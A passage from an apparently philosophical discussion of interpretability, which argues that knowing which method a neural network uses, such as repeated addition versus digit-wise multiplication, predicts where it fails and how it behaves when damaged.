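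The reader's view is more plausible as a claim about what makes faithfulness worth having. The limits of real networks also support it. Repeated addition takes more steps as the first number grows, but a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers. A network that did one addition at a time would eventually run out of layers, so the assumption that both models are right on every input is an idealisation. Knowing which method a model uses would help us guess where it will fail.

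But one might also want to know what a model would do if it were damaged, which predictions about new inputs don't cover. Suppose the inputs stay the same, but damage makes each model skip a step. The first model might leave out one addition and return 70, while the second might leave out the tens and return 24. The definition of behaviour could reasonably be extended to include the outputs of a damaged or edited network, but those outputs depend on the network's intermediate states, so predicting them would require the intensional facts that the original definition left out.
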